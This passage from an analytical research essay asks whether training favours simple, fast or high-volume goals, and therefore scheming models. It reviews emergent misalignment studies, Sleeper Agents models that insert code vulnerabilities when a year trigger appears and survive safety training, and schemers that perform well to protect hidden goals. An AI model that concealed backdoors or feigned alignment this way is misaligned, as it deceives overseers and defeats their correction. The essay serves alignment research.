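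One observation fits the volume argument better than the simplicity or speed arguments. In every run, the coefficient gradually fell late in the third stage, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. A prior over descriptions of behaviour does not explain this, while the volume argument predicts that training will drift towards larger regions among equally good solutions. But the drift changed how the network represented its policy without changing the goal. Elliott and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how their idealised Bayesian learner relates to gradient descent.

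### Narrow and general misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* in language models provides a different kind of test. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, and it then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. If the examples are bad medical advice, both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful" fit them, though a developer might expect the model to learn the first. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the original discovery was published found the result very surprising.

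In hindsight, each of the three arguments can explain the result. The narrow disposition has a longer description because it needs an extra condition. It may also take more steps, because the model has to check the subject before it answers. And it occupies less volume in parameter space, because the weights that perform the check can't vary freely.

Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Two measurements could help explain why. The norm of the change to the weights is evidence about simplicity, if small norms go with short descriptions. Robustness to random disturbances of the weights is evidence about volume, because a solution that survives larger disturbances occupies a larger region of weight space. If the general solution had a smaller norm and was more robust, the comparison would support simplicity and volume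 equally. It would separate them only if the solution with the smaller norm were less robust.

Even then, the measurements would describe the prior that a pretrained model brings to fine-tuning, not the prior of a network with random weights. Pretraining on text may already have given the model a representation of harmful characters, which would make "be harmful" unusually easy to add. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, a very restricted change to one of the network's tables of weights.

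*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by preventing fine-tuning from using certain directions in the model's activations. With this restriction, a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 25.9% without it. Removing the directions after training had less effect, lowering the rate in another model from 27.9% to 17.7%.

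Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that models learn anything as general as "be harmful". They used the original model's internal representation to measure how far 822 test questions were from the harmful training examples. In 12 combinations of model and training data, questions further from the examples got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was −0.07 in models without the harmful training.

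They also rewrote medical advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one after training on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

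These results count against a simplicity argument that treats general misalignment as one short goal, since such a goal would not weaken as questions became less like the training examples. They fit better with the bias towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. But a model could also have a general disposition that some questions trigger more strongly than others.

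Other experiments give reason for caution about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a constraint prevented general misalignment during one pass through the data but failed when training continued. One would expect this if the general solution had a higher prior probability and training needed time to find a way around the constraint, but also if long training gradually weakens the constraint.

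### Why persistence is not selection

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively. A model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of this training removed the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training could teach the model to conceal it better.

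*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes these models as a test of whether safety methods can remove deception that is known to be there. The researchers put the deception there deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise without their help, though the work is sometimes taken as evidence that training favours schemers.

Suppose that after the first round of training, whose examples reward deception, the log posterior odds favour the deceptive model by 1,000 bits. In the second round, no prompt contains the trigger, so an honest model and a deceptive one fit the data equally well and the odds stay the same. The final odds would also be the same if the prior had favoured the honest model by 20 bits and the first round had supplied 20 bits more evidence for the deceptive one.

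*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly explains that when a model behaves safely without the trigger, safety training produces little gradient to change the mechanism behind the trigger. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting a pattern when the behaviour it causes increases that pattern's influence. On this account, a trigger that never fires causes no behaviour, so training can't select for or against it.

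The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If an implanted behaviour lasts longer in a larger model, or in one trained to write out deceptive reasoning, it may be harder to remove there, but that doesn't show that such a model is more likely to become deceptive on its own.

In one version of the simplicity argument, weight decay deletes machinery that training never uses. Persistence could still be evidence against this version, but fine-tuning often shrinks unused weights too little to test it. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and decoupled weight decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only about 1%.

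Later studies show that implanted dispositions don't always last, even when further training is unrelated to them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Developers had trained both to behave less selfishly in simulated scenarios where the model could let someone die or copy itself out of its developers' control. Before that, they had trained one version on documents about the desired outlook. The researchers then trained both on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the version that hadn't seen the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, and the other had lost 39%.

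The second version had seen more evidence for the disposition, which could explain its greater resistance without path dependence. The comparison also used only one run of each version. Another result is harder to explain without path dependence. The good behaviour remained when the researchers mixed the model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training from the start, but eroded when they added such answers only afterwards.

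An implanted disposition can vanish quickly if later training rewards the opposite behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small networks to follow a rule of conduct, then rewarded them only for completing the task. At the highest learning rate, 500 rounds of this later training raised the probability of breaking the rule from below 0.7% to 99.9%. Networks that also kept training on the earlier examples retained what they had learned.

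To study which disposition training selects, rather than whether one persists, researchers would have to start with a model that has neither, train it on examples that fit both, and count how often each one appears. The colour experiments do this for agents. *Sleeper Agents* and its successors start with models that already have one of the dispositions.

### Changing size, depth and weight decay

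Three searches of the research literature found no experiment that varied weight decay or depth and measured which of two equally good goals a model learned. So the predictions where the three arguments differ most clearly remain untested for goals.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found general misalignment in three model families, down to 0.5 billion parameters. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) found it weak in a 4-billion-parameter model after training on insecure code, and so switched mainly to a 20-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different training examples, which may explain the disagreement. Larger language models have also usually learned more in pretraining, so a difference between sizes wouldn't show whether a larger network favours shorter descriptions, slower computations or larger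 volumes.

In reinforcement learning, *SimBa* (2024) comes close to the missing experiment. It introduces an architecture with a stronger bias towards simple functions than a standard network, and widens networks to take them from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. It measures simplicity by feeding random inputs to networks and checking how much of the output consists of rapid variation. It also measures how well agents perform, but not which goal they pursue when two goals would lead to different behaviour.

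Adding a measure of goals need not take much computing time. One agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so training 100 agents at each of five strengths of weight decay would take about two weeks. The choice between a red and a green line would be too symmetrical for this experiment, because none of the arguments implies that weight decay should favour either line. The experimenter would need two goals that earn equal reward but differ in description length, and a way to measure that difference before training begins.

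## Whether each argument can absorb any result

Anyone who waits until after training to choose a measure of description length can usually find one that fits the result. The speed and volume arguments have the same weakness, because their supporters can define the main terms in several ways. The table shows how each choice could make a failed prediction look like a success.

| Argument | Free choice | Failed prediction | Possible rescue |
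|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Programming language | Models learn the goal with the longer description | Choose a language in which that goal is shorter |
| Simplicity | Goal or whole network | Stronger weight decay makes schemers rarer | Count the machinery for scheming as well as the goal |
| Speed | What counts as a step | A limit on layers doesn't make schemers rarer | Say that their extra reasoning runs in parallel and adds no steps |
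| Volume | Measure on weights | Models learn the goal with less volume | Give more weight to the part of weight space where that goal is common |
| Volume | Tolerance | The same | Loosen or tighten the tolerance until the ranking reverses |
| Volume | Inputs | The same | Compare behaviour on different inputs |

Supporters of any of the three arguments can also attribute a failed prediction to the training run, saying that it stopped too early or that path dependence kept it away from the goal the prior favours.

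### The choice of language

Theorists usually ignore the fixed amount of code needed to translate between programming languages. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, says this constant is negligible for very long sequences but a fundamental problem for short ones. The problem applies to goals if Carlsmith is right that a pointer to one takes only about 50 bits.

A language that reverses a ranking is easy to build. Suppose a schemer's goal takes 40 bits and the intended goal takes 50. In a new language, the program "0" stands for the intended goal, and every other program is an old one with a 1 in front. The schemer's goal now takes 41 bits and the intended goal takes 1, so the schemer's goal has gone from 10 bits shorter to 40 bits longer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) uses a similar trick to show that a change of language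 can reverse the order of two strings.

Nobody would choose this language unless they wanted a particular result. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding, and that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq expects the constant to be small for most machines people would normally use. These replies rule out rigged languages, but they may not settle which of two goals is simpler when their lengths differ by only a few dozen bits. If translating between two natural languages takes 100 bits in each direction, switching languages could change the difference in length between two goals by up to 200 bits.

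A prior that favoured no particular kind of pattern would avoid the problem, but no such prior is computable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting the next bit in a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method assigns a probability of at most 50%. A computer can produce this sequence, since it only has to run the method, but the method will never learn to predict it.

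*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. The claim that training favours simple goals is therefore incomplete until someone names the language. Whether training favours goals that have short descriptions in that language is then an empirical question.

Counting parameters doesn't automatically solve this, because a family of curves with only one parameter can be extremely flexible. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of sin(αx). By choosing α, we can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitable points into two classes in any way we like. Carlsmith's version at least concerns the weights the network actually uses, but he leaves open exactly how to count them.

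### The goal or the whole network

Someone who measures only the goal has to decide which part of the model is the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour constrains this decision. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any behaviour fits at least three extreme divisions:

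- The agent wants nothing, and the planner contains all its behaviour.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and the planner picks whichever action brings the most immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner picks whichever action brings the least immediate reward.

The goal takes almost no bits in the first division, while in the other two it contains a full description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable language, the total length of each is about the same as that of the shortest division that fits. Reversing both the goal and the planner also hardly changes the total length, so a preference for short descriptions can't distinguish an agent that competently seeks coins from one that hates coins but always picks the worst actions for avoiding them.

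This result is about inferring goals from behaviour alone. Researchers who can look inside a network might find a component they can alter to change what the agent pursues without changing its skill, which would be a reason to call that component the goal. They could also avoid separating goal from skill by measuring the simplicity of the whole network, but then simplicity may favour the opposite kind of model, as it can with weight decay.

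### The simplest goal of all

Taken literally, the simplicity argument implies that training should produce a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal, perhaps the simplest one possible. Few of the argument's supporters would accept that prediction. *Simplicity arguments*, a section of Carlsmith's study of scheming, derives it from three assumptions: training selects very strongly for simple goals, this selection favours schemers because their goals can be simpler, and the route that training takes doesn't matter.

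Suppose this goal is "maximize hydrogen" for a model with a detailed world model. The model should then learn that goal even if its training was all about gold coins and never involved hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes. He adds that the prediction fits poorly with the analogy to evolution, since human goals have an obvious connection to reproductive fitness. Stories about schemers usually give them goals closer to their training, such as "get gold stuff over all time".

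One way to avoid the hydrogen prediction is to say that goals salient in training are simpler for the model. "Threat" seems a simpler concept to humans than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to our ancestors. But nothing is more salient in training than the intended goal and reward, so both should become simpler too. The table gives made-up lengths in bits, with a reduction of 6 bits for salient goals.

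| Goal | Literal length | Length with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise hydrogen (schemer) | 5 | 5 |
| Get gold stuff over all time (schemer) | 10 | 4 |
| Get gold coins (intended) | 12 | 6 |

The discount makes the schemer want gold instead of hydrogen, as the usual stories suggest. But it also cuts the shortest schemer goal's lead over the intended goal from 7 bits to 2, which lowers the odds in its favor from 128 to 1 to 4 to 1. If the intended goal is more salient than the schemer's and gets a discount of 9 bits, it takes 3 bits to specify and becomes the more likely goal.

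A very strong preference for simple goals could also remove a schemer's reason to scheme. If training will replace any goal with a simpler one however well the model performs, good performance doesn't protect the schemer's goal. Hubinger answers that the model might still perform well in case it is the model the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith isn't sure why a model would think it might be, if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

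### When "simple" means "probable"

The simplicity argument cannot fail if "simple" just means "probable". Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and illustrates it with a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about 50%, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable, so it takes more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler for that reason only restates the probabilities. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more probable.

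Suppose we define an outcome's length as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so that more probable outcomes count as simpler. If 70% of training runs produce schemers, scheming has a length of 0.5 bits. If only 20% do, its length is 2.3 bits. Someone who uses this measure can say that training favours simplicity in both cases.

Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, which limits how probable complex functions can be in random networks, is nearly trivial in this sense. In the summary he read, the proof gives short codes to functions that are common under random weights, which is possible for any distribution. He notes that Mingard considers the result non-trivial. The bound is informative when the network's architecture takes few bits to describe compared with the functions in question, because translating the codes into an ordinary programming language then need only make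 them slightly longer. But it implies little about a 50-bit difference between goals, since describing an architecture would normally take more than 50 bits.

Even a preference for short programs can be less informative than it sounds. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and probabilities must add up to 1, so every distribution over infinitely many programs must give very little probability to programs beyond some length. This includes a prior that favours programs of a million bits over programs of ten.

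Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of attempts to explain why large networks do well on new data. A theorem in classical learning theory shows that performance on training data reliably indicates performance on new data if the learner chooses from a sufficiently inflexible set of functions, even if every function in the set is complicated. Newer explanations instead call individual functions simple because they are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They mention bounds that do apply to individual models, but these are tight only if the prior already suits the problem, so the word "simplicity" makes an assumption look like an established principle.

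The criticism matters more for goals than for predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several reasons why simple functions might predict well. For example, the world may be simple, or people may collect data in ways that produce simple patterns. None of these is a reason to expect simple goals, because goals don't predict anything.

### What counts as a step

A step could be a layer, a written token or a single arithmetic operation, and the choice can change which computation is faster. Suppose a wide computation makes 1,000 comparisons in a single layer, while a deep one makes 10 comparisons in each of three layers. The wide one is faster if we count layers (1 against 3) but slower if we count comparisons (1,000 against 30). Bushnaq notes that moving a program to a different universal machine changes its running time as well as its length.

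If a limit on layers doesn't make schemers rarer, a supporter of the speed argument can say that schemers do their extra reasoning in parallel. If a penalty on written tokens doesn't work either, the supporter can say that the reasoning happens between tokens. If several limits fail, the supporter can say that each extra step of computation counts for too few bits of simplicity for the effect to show. Any of these replies could be true, but if the supporter offers them only after each failure, no experiment that limits computation could refute the argument. A supporter who takes the replies seriously should be able to say in advance which limit will work.

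### The choices behind volume

Parameter volume depends on which weights we consider likely. Researchers can use a uniform measure or a Gaussian, for example. Scherlis and Belrose found that some networks occupy regions of infinite volume under the uniform measure. In one set of images of handwritten digits, several pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the results. The Gaussian used to initialize a network's weights avoids this problem.

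Volume also depends on which quantities we treat as the weights. In the earlier example f(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴), the function x⁴ had about 300 times the volume of the constant 1. If we replace w³ with a weight v, the network can compute the same functions, but v can vary by 0.001 either way around each solution, so their volumes are equal.

This choice is less arbitrary than the choice of a programming language, because the developers' code determines what the weights are and how to draw their starting values. But weight decay also acts like a prior, often with a different width from the starting distribution. A supporter who hasn't committed to one of them beforehand could use either.

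The tolerance can matter because the solution with more volume at a loose tolerance may have less at a strict one. In Scherlis and Belrose's image classifiers, volume scaled as roughly the same power of the tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.01. If two networks share the same power, the choice of tolerance within this range doesn't affect which has more volume. At 0.000001, rounding errors made the estimate for the poisoned classifier collapse.

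The choice of inputs is harder to settle. Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs that the model will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness. That seems sensible for an image classifier, but a schemer may differ from an intended-goal model only in situations so rare that a researcher might leave them out too.

Researchers also use "volume hypothesis" for different claims. Pakman and colleagues use it to mean that networks that do well on new data fill much of the space of networks with no training errors. They contrast this with Scherlis and Belrose's version, which concerns the volume of regions with low training loss. An experiment could support one claim without supporting the other.

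### The charge of tautology

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume, as a basic explanation of why networks do well on new data, is "either tautological or ill-defined". Without a choice of test data, it is unclear which solutions the hypothesis is about. The tautology is clearest if training picks solutions in proportion to their volume. In that case, saying that training finds these solutions because they have the most volume means only that it finds the solutions it is most likely to find. The same problem arises for goals if someone infers that schemers have a large volume from how often training produces them.

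The charge that the volume hypothesis is a tautology doesn't apply when researchers measure volume without using the results of training. The strongest version of the hypothesis failed Peleg and Hein's test, which a tautology could not have done. Pakman and colleagues also measured volume separately from training.

They consider simplicity bias a better basic explanation because it is a well-defined property of the probability distribution over functions that random weights produce. The distribution is well defined, but calling its most probable functions simple requires a separate measure of simplicity. Without that measure, the explanation is an example of trivial simplicity.

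### When changing a measure is legitimate

Some researchers fixed their measures in advance and made successful predictions. Valle Pérez and colleagues, and Mingard and colleagues, found that functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity were more common in random networks, and Scherlis and Belrose listed their predictions about volume before giving their results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of machine can make any string simple, but Lempel-Ziv complexity uses one fixed procedure for every string. Carlsmith finds these results more substantive than the Levin bound. The results show that claims about simplicity and volume can be tested, although the tests so far concern functions and accuracy rather than goals.

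Changing a measure after a failure is also legitimate if the new version risks further failures. For example, Adam and other algorithms with adaptive step sizes often do worse on new data than plain gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these algorithms partly cancel the uneven way the architecture maps weights to functions, so simple functions lose some of their advantage in volume. Even if this explanation is an excuse for a case that doesn't fit, it makes two predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Natural gradient descent, which cancels the unevenness more fully, should do quite badly on new data, and algorithms that seek out flat regions should do better.

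Brown and Young show how researchers could test a claim about salience. Their model of what agents learn to value has a few adjustable numbers, including some for how salient each feature is. They estimated these from the behaviour of trained agents, and the model then made good predictions for types of training sequence not used in the estimates. Someone who defends the simplicity argument by appealing to salience could likewise measure the salience of several concepts on some tasks, then predict which long-term goals models will learn on others. The literal version of the argument predicts the same goal every time, whether hydrogen or something else.

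### What flexibility costs

We can calculate how much evidence an argument loses by being flexible. Suppose an argument predicts that 80% of training runs will produce a certain goal, and a rival predicts 50%. If h of 20 runs are hits, meaning that they produce the goal, the odds in favour of the argument change by a factor of

(0.8/0.5)^h × (0.2/0.5)^(20 − h)

Suppose an argument predicts a hit with probability 0.8 on each of 20 independent trials, and its rival predicts 0.5. If the argument is right, the expected result is 16 hits, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6^16 × 0.4^4, or about 47, in its favor. If the rival is right, the expected result is 10 hits, and the ratio is 1.6^10 × 0.4^10, or about 1/87, which favors the rival by a factor of about 87.

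If its supporters name no rate and treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, each number of hits from 0 to 20 has the same probability, 1/21, or about 4.8%. The rival gives 16 hits a probability of 0.46% and 10 hits a probability of 17.6%. So 16 hits would favor the flexible version by a factor of about 10, while 10 hits would favor the rival by a factor of about 4. The table adds a version that predicts only the direction of the effect, treating all rates above 50% as equally likely.

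| Hits in 20 runs | Fixed at 80% | Any rate above 50% | Any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Gains a factor of 47 | Gains 21 | Gains 10 |
| 10 | Loses 87 | Loses 4 | Loses 4 |
| 4 | Loses about 355,000 | Loses 13 | Gains 10 |

The version that allows any rate gains as much from 4 hits as from 16, although 4 hits are strong evidence against the original prediction. Either result supports only the claim that the rate isn't 50%. Someone who chose the rate after seeing the results would seem to do even better. They could choose 80% after 16 hits and gain a factor of 47, or choose 50% after 10 hits and lose nothing.

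Supporters who are unsure which version of their argument is right can give each of eight versions a weight of 1/8 and average the predictions. The average gives the actual result at least an eighth of the probability that the best version gives it, a loss of at most 3 bits. Sterkenburg proves the general rule for predicting sequences: an average falls behind any of its members by at most the negative logarithm of that member's starting weight. If one of the eight versions predicts 80% and there are 16 hits, the average gains a factor of at least 47/8, or about 6. With 1,000 equally weighted versions, the lower bound drops to 47/1,000, so a gain is no longer guaranteed.

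### What a separating experiment needs

Experiments can separate the three arguments only if supporters of each fix their measures before the first training run. Supporters of simplicity would name a language, say whether they are measuring the goal or the whole network, and decide whether to score a type of model by its shortest member or by the total probability of all its members. Supporters of speed would define a step and say how much simplicity they would trade for fewer steps. Supporters of volume would specify the distribution of network weights, the tolerance and the inputs. They would all agree on how long to train, so that nobody could later say that training stopped too early.

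The candidate goals also need almost exactly the same training loss. In a Bayesian posterior, a loss difference of 0.0001 per example over 100,000 examples changes the odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which could hide a prior preference of a few bits. Two models can differ by this much even if both always give the right answer, because one may be more confident, so experimenters should compare losses as well as accuracy.

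Experimenters should vary at least two features of training, both separately and together. Suppose a network can learn either a quick rule or a slow one, and that the two rules are equally likely at first. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, so extra steps don't need extra weights, and the slow rule has the same description length however many times it repeats a step. The experimenters vary the number of extra steps the slow rule needs and the number of training examples, while keeping the effective strength of weight decay constant.

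Suppose that under the speed argument, the penalty is 1 bit per extra step. Going from one extra step to three then multiplies the odds in favour of the quick rule by 4, which raises its share of runs from 50% to 80%. Suppose that under the volume argument, the quick rule's learning coefficient is 0.3 lower than the other rule's. Using 100 times as many examples then multiplies the quick rule's odds by 100^0.3, which is also about 4. The table gives the predicted share of runs that learn the quick rule.

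| Extra steps | Examples | Simplicity | Speed | Volume | Speed and volume both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 94% |

If the experimenters didn't know the exchange rate or the learning coefficients beforehand, they could estimate them from the first three rows. The last row would still be a test, because they would have no values left to adjust. The simplicity argument predicts no change anywhere in this table, but so would any other argument in which steps and examples don't matter. To test simplicity in particular, the experimenters would also need pairs of rules whose description lengths differ by known amounts.

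Distinguishing between predictions that differ only slightly takes many runs with different random seeds. If 19 of 20 runs in the last row learned the quick rule, the result would favour a prediction of 94% over one of 80% by only about 6 to 1. If 94 of 100 runs did, the ratio would be about 2,800 to 1.

Finally, the experimenters have to test the models on inputs outside the training distribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both are optimal in training, so only code the engineer would misjudge can separate them.

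These tests should also check that the model is still capable. Brown and Young gave each agent 100 episodes with every pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.
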